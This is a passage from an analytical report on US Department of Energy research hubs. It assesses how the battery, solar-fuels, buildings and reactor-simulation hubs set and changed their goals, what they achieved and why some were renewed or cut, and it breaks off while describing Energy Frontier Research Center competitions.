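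### Why the renewal had no number

DOE renewed JCESR in September 2018 for a planned five years. The hub's new aim was to understand battery materials atom by atom and design them for "a diversity of batteries for a diversity of uses". It set milestones for flow-battery molecules, multivalent materials and the way charged atoms interact with the liquid or solid around them, but did not promise a battery.

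One of the two main reasons JCESR's scientists gave was that lithium-ion batteries had achieved much of the original goal. Crabtree told DOE's advisers in 2022 that energy storage had expanded beyond the first plan, and he credited lithium-ion with the fivefold cost reduction on the grid.

The other was that the original plan had imagined one battery for both cars and the grid, but the uses that lithium-ion could not serve differed too much to share one pair of energy and cost targets. Trahey and colleagues give the example of a regional passenger plane, which would need at least 800 Wh/kg, twice JCESR's old target, but whose owner would care little about the battery's price. A grid that runs mostly on wind and sunlight needs very cheap storage that lasts for days, whereas lithium-ion typically discharges for four to six hours.

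This is a good argument against the old target, but it doesn't explain why the hub could not have set several new ones, such as 800 Wh/kg for aircraft and a price per kWh for storage lasting 100 hours. JCESR's update gives another reason for the change: the first term had exposed gaps in basic knowledge that held back further development. If so, new targets might have been only guesses. The change was also convenient for JCESR, because it is much harder to show that a hub has failed to understand something than that it has missed a price target.

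### The two successors

In September 2024, DOE chose two new battery hubs and offered them a combined total of up to $125 million over five years, about what JCESR alone had received for its first term. Argonne leads one of them, the Energy Storage Research Alliance, which continues much of JCESR's later approach. The Alliance aims to control chemical reactions in batteries at the molecular level, eventually for use in heavy vehicles and the grid.

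Stanford University leads the Aqueous Battery Consortium, which works more narrowly on batteries with water-based electrolytes, mainly for long-duration storage on the grid. Water is cheap and does not burn. However, Linda Nazar, the consortium's chief scientist and formerly a lead scientist at JCESR, listed serious obstacles in Energy-Storage.news' *Stanford, Argonne National Lab lead US DOE-funded hubs*. Water-based batteries store little energy for their size and have a low voltage, and the water can corrode the other materials. Many fail after a few hundred cycles, while JCESR's old specification for a grid battery was 7,000.

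It is too early to judge either hub, because both are just over two years old. At about that age, JCESR had only recently chosen its prototype directions.

### Whether a target like this is a good idea

Crabtree knew that five years was short, but he wrote in 2015 that JCESR had "deliberately chosen not to diminish its vision" in favour of safer goals. He reasoned that companies already had every incentive to make lithium-ion batteries 5% better, since even a small gain in such a large market pays well. Few would spend money on a completely new battery that might never work. A modest target would have drawn the hub into research that industry was doing anyway.

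The target was also useful inside the hub, because researchers could use the cost models to reject a material only if there was a threshold to compare it with. Without one, enthusiasts for lithium-oxygen could have kept pointing to its high theoretical energy density. Outsiders could also hold the hub to the target, since it is easy to see that three is less than five but hard to judge what 1,000 papers amount to.

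On the other hand, the five-year deadline was too short for the work from the start. Crabtree's chart of battery development allowed one to two years for a scientific breakthrough and two to five years for each of the next two stages, all before a proof-of-concept prototype. By that estimate, JCESR would have needed about five years even if nothing went wrong. People who expect to miss a target may stop taking it seriously or start describing it more loosely.

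A strict target can also rule out worthwhile research. The sulfur-and-air battery would have been no use in a car, and a director who cared only about energy density might have stopped it. JCESR's managers deserve credit for letting the work go ahead, much as Bell Labs had done with the transistor.

The most serious mistake was to treat competition from lithium-ion as predictable. JCESR had some historical evidence for this view, because lithium-ion packs had only halved in cost between 1991 and 2012. But Trahey and colleagues put the price at $1,100 per kWh in 2010, and if Crabtree's $825 for 2012 is comparable, the price was already falling by about 13% a year when the hub opened. At that rate, lithium-ion would reach one-fifth of its 2012 price in about 11 years, well before a new chemistry that left the laboratory in 2017 was likely to be in mass production. A hub that reviews its own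 chemistries every few months could also check the price of competing technology once a year and change its target when the competitor is about to meet it.

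## The solar fuels hub and the two centres that replaced it

The solar fuels hub also changed its goal when DOE renewed it. The Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis (JCAP), led by the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), opened in 2010. DOE awarded it up to $122 million for its first term, with the goal of making fuel from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide ten times as efficiently as a plant does.

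By 2015 JCAP had roughly reached that efficiency, but only for hydrogen, which contains no carbon, and only in a device that used expensive semiconductors and ran for about two days. It then turned to carbon-based fuels. In 2020 DOE replaced it with two smaller centres that do mostly basic science. None of the three has given industry a technology to manufacture, and DOE still funds the work.

### The goal in 2010

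*A Powerful Option in Plain Sight*, an early JCAP brochure, describes the aim as a prototype generator made of abundant elements and ten times as efficient as natural photosynthesis. JCAP planned to take the research far enough to hand private companies a technology they could manufacture. The possible fuels included hydrogen, methanol and denser fuels for aircraft.

Some of this was salesmanship, such as JCAP's prediction that its scientists would develop "more catalysts each day than have been developed in human history". The hub did build automated equipment for making and testing materials. *Final Science Report of the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis (JCAP)*, by Amashukeli, Atwater and colleagues, put the equipment's speed for carbon dioxide catalysts at 10 to 100 times that of traditional methods.

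Plants store 1% or less of the energy in sunlight, so the target of ten times their efficiency was about 10%, which is less demanding than it sounds. But plants also repair their photosynthetic machinery, which works for only 10 to 20 minutes before it needs repair. A manufactured device can neither repair nor reproduce itself, so Amashukeli and colleagues concluded that it would have to be durable as well as at least 10% efficient to be feasible.

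### How a device splits water

JCAP's hydrogen devices have five main parts. The light absorber is a semiconductor, like those in solar panels, and sunlight knocks electrons loose inside it. One catalyst takes electrons from water, which releases oxygen gas and leaves protons (hydrogen atoms without their electrons). A second catalyst joins protons and electrons to make hydrogen gas. A membrane between the two sides lets charged particles through but keeps the gases apart, because hydrogen and oxygen can explode when mixed. A thin coating protects the semiconductor from the surrounding liquid.

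The standard measure of such a device is its solar-to-hydrogen efficiency, the share of the energy in sunlight that ends up in the hydrogen:

efficiency = (current density × 1.23 volts × share of the current that makes hydrogen) ÷ power of the incoming light

Current density is the electric current per square centimetre of device. Splitting water takes at least 1.23 volts, so the hydrogen stores 1.23 joules of useful energy for each coulomb of charge. Suppose a device produces 8.1 milliamps per square centimetre in full sunlight, which delivers 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. Multiplying 8.1 milliamps by 1.23 volts gives about 10 milliwatts per square centimetre, so the efficiency is about 10% if all the current makes hydrogen. If a fifth of the current goes into other reactions, the efficiency falls to about 8%.

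A real device needs several tenths of a volt more than 1.23 volts to keep the reactions going. JCAP's most efficient devices therefore stacked two or three semiconductors, which add their voltages and absorb different parts of the spectrum.

The parts are difficult to choose separately. Water splitting works best in strong acid or strong base. In strong acid, the only oxygen catalysts that last contain iridium or ruthenium, which are extremely rare. Nickel works in strong base, but the base corrodes the semiconductor, so the device needs a good coating. JCAP also built a device with a nearly neutral liquid and no membrane. Its efficiency was 3.2%, and the gas on the oxygen side was up to 40% hydrogen, an explosion hazard.

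JCAP's experience strongly supports DOE's argument for coordinating such work in one hub. Its researchers found that the best catalyst for a particular light absorber could be very different from the best catalyst tested alone. Harry Atwater, a Caltech physicist who directed JCAP, gave another example in *Congressional Testimony* (2015). The catalysis group suggested trying films made of four elements, and within twelve weeks JCAP had made and screened the films, compared the best ones with known catalysts and tested them in a prototype.

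### What the hydrogen devices achieved

The results in the table are from Amashukeli and colleagues. *Towards High Solar to Fuel Efficiency* (Cheng, Richter and colleagues, 2020) is the source for the catalysts in the 2018 device.

| Hydrogen device | Efficiency | How long it ran | Light absorber | Catalysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong base (2015) | 10.5% in a small test cell, 8.6% in the complete prototype | More than 40 hours (test cell) | Gallium arsenide and indium gallium phosphide | Nickel-based |
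| Acid on one side, nearly neutral on the other (2016) | 10% | More than 100 hours | Gallium arsenide and indium gallium phosphide | Cobalt phosphide and nickel |
| Catalyst mesh in clear epoxy (2017) | Above 10% | About a week of simulated days and nights | The same two, plus germanium | Platinum and iridium |
| Record efficiency (2018) | 19.3% in acid, 18.5% in neutral liquid | – | Two semiconductors of the same family | Rhodium and ruthenium |
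| Water vapour instead of liquid | 14% | More than 1,000 hours | Semiconductors of the same family | – |
| Silicon and tungsten oxide | – | More than 20 hours | Silicon and tungsten oxide | Platinum on the hydrogen side |

The 19.3% record is impressive because the theoretical limit for that pair of semiconductors is about 23%, which leaves little to gain without changing the design. JCAP's ten-year retrospective, *Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis* (2020), describes the record as a rise from less than 1%. That starting figure is too low for the field as a whole, because researchers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory had reported 12.4% with similar semiconductors in 1998. JCAP can more credibly claim to have built complete devices that kept the two gases apart.

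According to the final report, several JCAP demonstrations met its goal of using abundant semiconductors and catalysts, exceeding 10% efficiency and running for "days to weeks and longer". That is fair for efficiency and running time, and JCAP also found good catalysts made of nickel and cobalt. But every device at 10% or above used gallium arsenide or related semiconductors, which are expensive and often contain indium, a metal about as rare as silver. In his message for the 2020 look back, Atwater still listed record efficiency with "inexpensive, abundant materials" as a challenge.

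The devices were also very small. The complete prototype from 2015 had an active area of one square centimetre and made about 3 millilitres of hydrogen an hour. At that rate, a device of about 300 square metres would take a sunny day to make the 5 kilograms that fill the tank of a hydrogen car.

Durability was further off than efficiency. JCAP's researchers modelled a hypothetical plant producing 220,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year. In their base case, the plant took about eight years to produce as much energy as was needed to build and run it, and a cheaper thin-film design cut this to 3.9 years. By comparison, 1,000 hours of full sunlight is about six months' worth in a sunny place. The best device may well have been able to run longer, but JCAP had not shown that any device would last long enough to produce as much energy as went into it.

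JCAP met several of its original requirements, but no single prototype was efficient, durable, cheap and made of abundant materials. None of its hydrogen devices used carbon dioxide.

### The move to carbon dioxide

In 2015 DOE renewed the hub for five years at $15 million a year, down from about $24 million a year in the first term. Caltech's *JCAP Receives 5-Year $75M Funding Renewal* announced that the hub would emphasize turning carbon dioxide into chosen products.

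There were good reasons to want a carbon-based fuel. Hydrogen is bulky and hard to store and distribute, while liquid fuels made from carbon dioxide could use existing tanks, pipelines and engines. Carbon dioxide had also been part of the hub's mission from the start.

JCAP's *Who we are* describes the hydrogen phase as completed in September 2015. That is generous, since the hub had nothing ready for a manufacturer yet. Some hydrogen work evidently continued, because JCAP set its efficiency record in 2018.

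Carbon dioxide is harder to work with than water. Splitting water makes only one fuel, hydrogen, and each molecule takes two electrons. Making a molecule of ethanol from carbon dioxide takes twelve, and the reaction can go in a different direction at many points along the way, so it usually produces a mixture. After a long search, JCAP's researchers concluded that copper and its alloys were the only catalysts that could efficiently make anything more complex than carbon monoxide, and copper is not very selective.

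Carbon dioxide also has to reach the catalyst, but little of it dissolves in water. JCAP therefore used porous electrodes that bring the gas straight to the catalyst. Even then, some of the gas reacts with the alkaline liquid and escapes through the membrane. In one JCAP model, a device with a common type of membrane could use only 14.4% of the carbon dioxide for reactions that take six electrons. A two-layer membrane raised this to 66%.

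Atwater's testimony described a lower efficiency target for the second term. The new devices had to be more efficient than plants, but not necessarily ten times as efficient. They also had to rival plants in selectivity, the ability to make mainly the desired product. The goal was to produce a hydrocarbon or alcohol fuel with at least the heating value of methanol.

The best-known carbon dioxide device reached 19.1% efficiency, about the same as the hydrogen record, and ran for more than 150 hours without declining. Outdoors in Pasadena it peaked at 18.7% and averaged 5.8% over the day. But it made carbon monoxide, which is neither a hydrocarbon nor an alcohol and has about half as much energy per kilogram as methanol, though chemical plants can combine it with hydrogen to make liquid fuels. Another device turned 10% of the energy in sunlight into formate, which isn't a hydrocarbon or an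 alcohol either.

For the products JCAP wanted, the efficiency was 1.5%, achieved by a device that made mainly ethylene, ethanol and propanol. The device was slightly more efficient than plants, but its mixed output made it less selective than a plant making sugar. Amashukeli and colleagues acknowledged that durability, cost and selectivity all remained unsolved problems.

JCAP closed in September 2021, after a one-year extension with no additional funding. It had produced more than 775 papers and trained about 250 students, postdocs and staff. Its standard tests for catalysts may prove as useful as any of its devices. Before JCAP, laboratories had measured hundreds of catalysts in different ways, so nobody could compare them reliably. Journals now routinely expect results from JCAP's tests, according to the final report.

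### LiSA and CHASE

In July 2020, DOE announced $100 million over five years for two successors. The larger, the Liquid Sunlight Alliance (LiSA), was to receive about $60 million. Caltech leads it, Atwater became its director, and Berkeley Lab is again a main partner. The Center for Hybrid Approaches in Solar Energy to Liquid Fuels (CHASE) received the other $40 million (UNC-Chapel Hill, *Department of Energy funds milestone North Carolina-led initiative to advance solar energy*, 2020). It has more than 35 investigators at six institutions, none of which had been a JCAP partner. Together the two centres were to get $20 million a year, more than JCAP's annual funding in its second term.

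LiSA uses "co-design", developing the parts of a device together so that each step of the reaction takes place in surroundings that suit it. This follows from JCAP's finding that parts behave differently in combination. CHASE combines semiconductors with molecular catalysts. Chemists can adjust a molecule more precisely than a copper surface, which may help with selectivity, but molecules tend to break down sooner. Funding both centres was a sensible hedge, because JCAP's long search had found only one good conventional catalyst, copper.

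In 2024, Berkeley Lab listed five potential breakthroughs from its LiSA teams:

- a device with silicon nanowires that ran day and night for several days
- computer models of how ions and molecules move through a device
- a model of how fast ions form when a metal corrodes
- X-ray methods for watching a copper catalyst at work
- two ways to deal with corrosion: an oxide coating that let a device make ethylene from carbon dioxide with sunlight, and a solar-panel material that makes carbon monoxide and formic acid without any coating.

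The corrosion work addresses a problem that JCAP left open. The nanowire device is less convincing as a solar technology, because it ran around the clock on light from LEDs, which need their own source of electricity. Berkeley Lab gave no figures for the efficiency, cost or lifetime of any of these devices, so it is hard to tell how much closer they are to practical use than JCAP's.

Both centres' five-year terms were due to end in 2025, but funding continued. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request for the program, *Basic Energy Sciences*, shows $20.8 million a year for solar fuels hubs in 2025 and 2026 and the same amount requested for 2027. DOE does not appear to have announced whether it renewed the two centres or extended their old awards. LiSA, at least, seems to be active. In 2026 Caltech still described one of its researchers as a LiSA team leader, and in October it announced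 a new project that builds on LiSA's research (*DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission*, 2026).

### A sensible retreat or a moved goal

| | JCAP from 2010 | JCAP from 2015 | LiSA and CHASE from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A prototype and a technology that companies could manufacture | The "scientific foundation" for a scalable technology | Scientific principles for making liquid fuels from sunlight |
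| Main fuel | Hydrogen | Hydrocarbons and alcohols | Carbon-based liquid fuels |
| Efficiency target | Ten times that of plants | Above that of plants | No figure in LiSA's announcement |
| Award per year | About $24 million | $15 million | $20 million |

On a favourable reading, JCAP learned from its prototypes that the science was not ready. Its early brochure had predicted that the first prototypes would "expose gaps where new science is needed". There was also nobody to take over the work. Atwater told Congress that no solar fuels industry existed, partly because the basic problems were unsolved. JCAP could have spent years engineering a device that no company wanted, so going back to the science was probably a better use of the money.

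The less favourable reading is that each new goal was harder to fail, as with the battery hub's second term. The wording also softened, from "a cost-effective method" of making fuel in Atwater's 2015 description of JCAP's aim to "new and effective ways" in a later version of JCAP's website. The hub was no longer publicly committed to cost-effectiveness, which was the hardest part of its original promise.

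Both readings are partly right. Carbon dioxide was a reasonable choice of problem, and JCAP took on harder chemistry instead of continuing to set hydrogen records. But the need for more science doesn't explain why it changed fuels. Making cheap semiconductors that survive for years in water is also a scientific problem, and solving it would have helped with either fuel. DOE and JCAP could have explained why they were leaving that problem unsolved for hydrogen, instead of calling the phase complete.

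They could also have compared JCAP's devices with equipment already on sale. A good solar panel turns a little over 20% of sunlight into electricity, and an electrolyser, a machine that splits water with electricity, can store about two-thirds of that energy in hydrogen. Together they are about 15% efficient, and their parts last for years. A single device that does both jobs has to be cheaper than this pair to be worth making, but the target of ten times the efficiency of plants did not measure cost. JCAP's best carbon dioxide device was itself a solar cell connected to an electrolyser. The goals Atwater presented for the second term did not include beating the separate machines on cost.

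The 2020 arrangement is easier to defend than the 2015 renewal because it promised less and brought in new people with a different approach. DOE's ten-year limit on hubs did little to restrict the program. JCAP's funding ended on schedule, but its director and two main institutions went straight on to the larger of the new awards. Counting both of JCAP's terms, DOE had by then offered up to $297 million for solar fuels over fifteen years.

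## Why the buildings hub was cut and the reactor simulation hub renewed

DOE renewed the battery and solar fuels hubs even though both fell short of their original goals. The hub for energy-efficient buildings lost more than half its funding before its first term ended, and DOE never renewed it. The hub for simulating nuclear reactors began in the same year as the buildings hub, also with $22 million. DOE renewed it for a second term in 2015, and it spent $232 million over ten years.

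The reactor hub had a few large customers who told it what they needed, and it made software that they could check against measurements from working reactors. The buildings hub was trying to reach thousands of small property owners while helping to revive part of Philadelphia. This contrast probably explains much of why the reactor hub was renewed and the buildings hub was cut, but the two differed in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

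### A research hub and a development project

In February 2010, DOE invited bids for the buildings hub jointly with the Departments of Commerce, Labor and Education, the Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation. The agencies wanted a "regional innovation cluster" that would develop and sell ways to save energy in buildings. Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) won with a plan for the Philadelphia Navy Yard, a shipyard that had closed in 1995 and was becoming a business campus.

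The award was worth $129 million over five years from several federal sources, according to Purdue University's *Purdue part of national team to pioneer energy-efficient buildings* (2010). DOE's limit for a hub was $122 million, so the other agencies seem to have contributed only about $7 million. In return for this small share, the hub took on a lot of extra work, with objectives that included recruiting students, training workers, reaching underserved groups and advising small businesses. It also helped foreign companies expand into the Philadelphia market.

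The hub was first called the Greater Philadelphia Innovation Cluster. Its best-known target was to cut the energy use of commercial buildings in the region by 20% by 2020. The target was as definite as the battery hub's, but the hub had little control over the result because building owners would have to decide on the work and pay for it. The award would also run out years before 2020.

Even measuring progress toward a 20% cut in energy use across a whole region would have been difficult. The hub once hired three companies to audit the energy use of its own headquarters and got three different results, according to University City Science Center's *EEB Hub*. Laurie Actman, the deputy director, took this as evidence that building owners needed better guidance, and she was probably right.

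The research topic was more sensible. The hub focused on improving small and medium-sized buildings, which make up 99% of existing commercial buildings and use about half the energy. Their owners rarely have staff who understand energy use, and the contractors they hire often specialize in one thing, such as lighting or roofs. Few companies were doing research for this market.

### The Senate committee's case against the hub

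In June 2013, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2014* (2013) recommended no money for the hub and told DOE to close it. Congress had by then appropriated $80 million, of which the hub had spent $55 million, and the committee had "seen no measurable benefit from this investment". It gave several reasons:

- The hub had never set key deliverables for its five-year term.
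- It was more focused on Philadelphia's economy than on a national program for saving energy.
- DOE's own buildings program was already doing most of the work in the hub's plan.
- An independent review in 2012 had found the hub poorly managed and without measurable goals, and the committee had seen no improvement since.

The committee also blamed DOE for weak oversight at the start, which it attributed partly to the number of agencies and partners involved.

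Paul Hallacher, the hub's director, rejected the criticism. "We have indeed met our milestones," he said in WHYY's *U.S. Senate committee moves to defund Philadelphia’s Energy Efficient Buildings Hub*, adding that the hub's work was already affecting energy efficiency in buildings. The hub was two and a half years old and had broken ground on a "living laboratory" only two months earlier. About 90% of its budget was federal money, and Hallacher said it could not continue without DOE.

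Penn State defended the hub at greater length in its final report, the Consortium for Building Energy Innovation's *Fiscal Year 2010 Energy Efficiency Building Systems Regional Innovation Cluster Initiative* (2016). The report lists demonstrations in 36 commercial buildings and more than 20 packages of heating and cooling improvements. It says these packages halve the energy used for heating and cooling and pay for themselves in under four years, though its summary gives a wider range of savings for its technology packages, from 10% to 50%. The hub also developed software that detects faults in heating and cooling equipment, with false alarms less than 1% of the time.

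These are useful results, and "no measurable benefit" was probably too harsh. But the report supports some of the committee's complaints. Many of the hub's objectives were hard to fail, because they were to have something "demonstrated and deployed" or "fully underway". Two of its three main goals became official only in the fourth year. When the hub compared its results with its objectives, it counted more than 400 events and 50 newsletters but gave no figure for energy use in the region. One entry still says that the hub "developed X case studies", because nobody had filled in the number.

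The complaint about Philadelphia is less fair to Penn State, because the federal invitation had asked for a regional cluster and the university proposed one. If this was a mistake, DOE and its partner agencies made it before Penn State had spent anything.

### Two more years on less money

Congress kept the hub open, but its funding fell from about $25 million a year to about $10 million for 2014, and its partners from roughly 25 to 14, according to Technical.ly's *After 50% cut in federal funding, what’s next for Navy Yard building-tech* (2014). Actman became interim director in August 2013, and Martha Krebs later took over permanently.

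In May 2014 the hub took its third name, the Consortium for Building Energy Innovation. ACHR News' *Consortium for Building Energy Innovation Introduces New Name, New Website* (2014) described the change as part of a move from a regional cluster to a research centre working closely with DOE's buildings office. The hub's goal was now to develop and demonstrate ways to halve the energy use of existing buildings by 2030. This goal was at least national, but its target date was even further beyond the end of the award.

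DOE also began to direct individual projects. It asked the hub to stop developing new software and instead help improve and spread DOE's own tools. The hub had already built prototypes of three programs, for auditing a building, comparing possible improvements and advising designers, but at DOE's request it stopped work on them before release. This reduced the duplication the committee had complained about, but it also meant that some of the hub's early work never reached building owners. The hub closed at the end of its five-year agreement.

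### How the reactor hub's software worked

Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the other hub, the Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL). Light water reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel, and every commercial power reactor in the United States at the time was one. CASL's main product was the Virtual Environment for Reactor Applications (VERA), a set of linked programs that calculate conditions throughout a reactor's core.

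The core of a typical pressurized water reactor, the most common type, has nearly 51,000 metal rods filled with about 18 million uranium pellets. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which heats the pellets and releases more neutrons. Water flowing past the rods carries the heat away and slows the neutrons, making them more likely to split other atoms. When the water in one part of the core gets hotter, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so the power there tends to fall.

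It is therefore impossible to calculate the power accurately without knowing the temperature of the water, or the temperature without knowing the power. The industry's older programs often handled one kind of physics at a time and used assumed values for the rest. Engineers allowed for the errors by keeping the reactor well away from its limits, which is safe but means generating less electricity or buying more fuel. VERA instead calculates the neutrons, heat, water flow and chemistry together, rod by rod. (The link to its most detailed fuel program runs only one way. That program uses the calculated power and water conditions but does not send corrections back.)

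The hub's most important problem shows why this matters. Nickel and iron particles in the cooling water form deposits, called crud, on the hottest fuel rods. Operators dissolve boron in the water to absorb neutrons and help control the reaction. Some of this boron collects in the crud, where it reduces power nearby and shifts power to other parts of the core. The operator may then have to run the whole reactor at lower power. Predicting this requires modelling the chemistry of the deposits, the boiling at the surface of each rod and the movement of neutrons together, because they all affect one another.

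Crud was one of six "challenge problems" that CASL chose because the industry had a lot of money at stake in them. The table describes all six and how far the hub got with each, based on the final report by CASL (2020).

| Problem | What happens | Progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Crud | Deposits corrode the rods or shift the reactor's power | Predictions for each rod, after adjustment to data from the particular plant |
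| Pellet-clad interaction | Pellets press on the metal tube around them, which can crack when power changes quickly | Analysis of failed rods at the Watts Bar 1 reactor in Tennessee, which pointed to an outside cause such as damaged pellets |
| Grid-to-rod fretting | Flowing water makes rods rub against the grids that hold them | A model of the wear, and a new test rig to check it |
| Departure from nucleate boiling | A layer of steam insulates a rod, which then overheats | "Significant progress" towards full prediction |
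| Reactivity insertion accident | A control rod shoots out of the core and power surges | A simulation of a new reactor design that took about 26 hours on a supercomputer |
| Loss-of-coolant accident | Cooling water escapes and the fuel overheats | General agreement with experiments on bursting rods |

The report says that CASL completed the challenge problems, but some of the entries in the last column suggest that this overstates the results. Crud was still hard to predict for a plant without good records, and many of the plants at risk had little data on it because they had avoided the problem for years by running cautiously. But the hub could show what it had done on each problem, and engineers could judge whether it was enough.

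### Tests against real reactors

CASL had a good opportunity to test VERA in 2016, when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, started up its Watts Bar 2 reactor. The country had not put a new nuclear plant online for over two decades (Godfrey and Franceschini). CASL's analysts made their predictions before the startup, so they could not adjust the model to fit the results. Doug Kothe, CASL's first director, said in *CASL wraps up 10 years of solving nuclear problems* (Bumpus, 2020) that the industry had "difficulty envisioning" how to use VERA on real problems until VERA matched reactor data.

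CASL also predicted the startup of four reactors in China, the first of Westinghouse's AP1000 design. One prediction was the concentration of boron in the reactor water at which the chain reaction would just sustain itself at almost no power. The measurements differed from VERA's prediction by 6 to 14 parts per million. Some of this difference came from the reactors and the instruments, because the measurements varied even though the four reactors had the same design and VERA made the same prediction for each.

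These tests are good evidence that VERA was accurate, but they don't show that the industry needed it. According to CASL, the AP1000 results also confirmed the values Westinghouse had used in its design, so existing methods had evidently predicted these startups well too. The case for VERA rests more on problems such as crud, where the older methods leave out much of the physics.

Westinghouse also did its own comparison of predictions with measurements, covering 27 fuel cycles at eleven plants, and called the differences "generally very good". (A fuel cycle is the period between refuellings, often 18 months.) Westinghouse was a founding member of CASL and so not disinterested, but it also designed reactors and had reason to care whether the software worked.

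### The second term and the users after 2020

DOE extended CASL in January 2015, more than a year before the Watts Bar 2 test, when the evidence was mostly about reactors already running. *VERA Benchmarking Results for Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 1 Cycles 1-12* calls VERA's simulation of a core in steady operation one of the most important achievements of CASL's first term.

In its second term, CASL was to finish the software for pressurized water reactors, get companies to use it, and extend it to small modular reactors and boiling water reactors. The work on boiling water reactors went slowly. They make up about a third of the American fleet, and the steam in their cores is difficult to model. In 2020 they were still the subject of a separate two-year project with the power company Exelon.

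Besides getting the physics right, CASL had to make its software, VERA, practical for companies to use. Its council of industry advisers wanted the software to be "used and useful", so the hub spent about $15 million on work such as writing manuals, training users and bringing VERA up to the nuclear industry's quality standard. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for power companies, took the first commercial licence. By September 2020, VERA had six commercial licences, with eleven more pending, and a users' group with members from 23 organizations.

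DOE gave the users' group $3 million to start and expected members' fees to support it within several years. It is unclear whether they did, but people still use the software. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Advanced modeling accelerates nuclear energy* describes using VERA to study how fuel would behave if existing reactors ran at higher power, and the *ORNL FFESD Capabilities Factsheet June 2026* (2026) still lists VERA among the laboratory's main programs. DOE funds the higher-power study through the simulation program that took over VERA's development when the hub closed. VERA has fared better than the buildings hub's software, but its continued use with DOE funding falls short of the industry paying for its own tool.

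The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, also received training and worked with CASL to link VERA to the commission's own programs. But CASL acknowledged that getting approval to use VERA in safety cases would be too expensive for existing fuels unless the economic gain was large. It thought VERA had better prospects with new fuels, which need approval anyway.

### Five differences between the hubs

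CASL's customers, including TVA, Westinghouse and the Electric Power Research Institute, were partners in the hub from the beginning. John Turner, an early member of the hub, told Bumpus that they came to it saying "We need help here". Reactor owners also supplied data for testing the software. The buildings hub worked with cities, utilities and large property owners, but the small owners it most wanted to reach were too numerous and too busy to play the same role. This made its job harder, but it may also have made public money more useful, since nobody else was likely to do the work.

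CASL's product was easier to measure than the buildings hub's. CASL released a first version of its software after one year. Turner admitted that it would look underwhelming now, but DOE and the industry could examine it. The buildings hub produced guides, courses, software and demonstrations, and no single test could show whether the whole set was working.

**Management experience.** Oak Ridge was used to running large scientific projects with outside partners. Penn State had to assemble a hub at a site far from its main campus, and the 2012 review apparently found that it had done this badly. DOE did renew another university-led hub, the one for solar fuels, but the experience of its partner Berkeley Lab may have helped.

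**Competing purposes.** CASL trained students and had many partners, but nearly all its work served its software. At the Navy Yard, a project could be good for Philadelphia without saving much energy, or the reverse. The hub's managers had to satisfy agencies with different goals, and the Senate committee then judged the hub mainly on energy.

**The sponsoring office.** The Office of Nuclear Energy sponsored CASL, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy sponsored the buildings hub. The efficiency office already had a large buildings program with its own software, so it had less need of what the hub was making. But it also sponsored the critical materials hub at Ames Laboratory in Iowa. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $25 million for the Ames hub in the same report that told DOE to close the buildings hub. DOE later renewed the Ames hub, which became the Critical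 Materials Innovation Hub. The office that replaced its sponsor has "critical minerals" in its name, which suggests that the subject has become even more popular.

### How much three hubs can prove

All five differences favoured CASL, so comparing it with the buildings hub cannot show which of them mattered. The Ames hub helps isolate only one difference, the sponsor. It survived under the efficiency office, so having that sponsor was not enough on its own to get the buildings hub cut. The Ames hub provides little evidence about competing purposes, because DOE gave a regional development mission only to the buildings hub, which also had the other problems.

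Politics may also have played a part. Ernest Moniz, who was Secretary of Energy when DOE renewed CASL, had chaired its board for its first two years, so he probably knew its work unusually well. There is no sign that he intervened, and the Senate committee had praised CASL independently in 2013.

A general shortage of money is a less likely explanation for the Senate committee's decision, because the committee proposed about $470 million more for the efficiency office than in the previous year and still wanted to close the hub. The House bill offered $65 million for DOE's entire buildings program, compared with $224 million in the Senate bill, according to a budget comparison by the Alliance to Save Energy (2013), an advocacy group. Bargaining between the two chambers may have influenced how much the hub finally received.

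The best evidence for why the hub was cut is what people wrote at the time. The committee cited missing deliverables, poor management, the hub's regional mission and its overlap with DOE's existing program. The hub's own final report confirms at least that its goals came late and were loosely worded. The regional mission and the overlap were there from the start, so DOE could have dealt with them in the 2010 invitation, before it chose Penn State. It could also have used the invitation to ask every bidder what it would deliver by the end of the fifth year.

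## Energy Frontier Research Centers as a portfolio renewed by competition

An Energy Frontier Research Center (EFRC) must compete with other centres and new teams for its next term, whereas DOE reviewed each hub on its own when deciding whether to renew it. Most EFRCs eventually lose: of the 46 that DOE chose in 2009, 24 closed after five years and only three still had funding after the 2022 contest. DOE has started 61 others since the first round.

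The competitions have made it easier for DOE to stop funding a centre than a hub. It is hard to tell whether a centre achieves more than its scientists would have with separate grants, because DOE's published results have no comparison group.

### From workshop to award

According to DOE's *EFRC Fact Sheet*, the subjects come from workshops that BES has held since 2003. At each one, scientists in a field write a report with a short list of "priority research directions". One direction in the battery report, for example, is to control the layer that forms where an electrode meets the electrolyte. Applicants must show that their work addresses one of these directions.

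DOE decides which reports count in each contest. Its 2026 call, DOE Office of Science's *Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRCs)* (2026), lists seven reports and four additional topics chosen by the department. Existing centres may apply under any direction in the battery report, but new teams may apply under only two. The 2024 contest was narrower. insideHPC's *DOE Office of Science* (2024) reported that centres could seek renewal only in manufacturing, quantum information science and environmental management (mainly the cleanup of nuclear waste). A centre that does good science can therefore still lose its funding because DOE has chosen other subjects.

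Teams first submit a short pre-application. For 2026, it included a two-page project description that had to explain why the work needed "an integrated, multi-disciplinary research team", according to Stony Brook University's *DOE Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRC)*. Each institution could lead at most three applications, so Stony Brook held its own contest three weeks before DOE's deadline.

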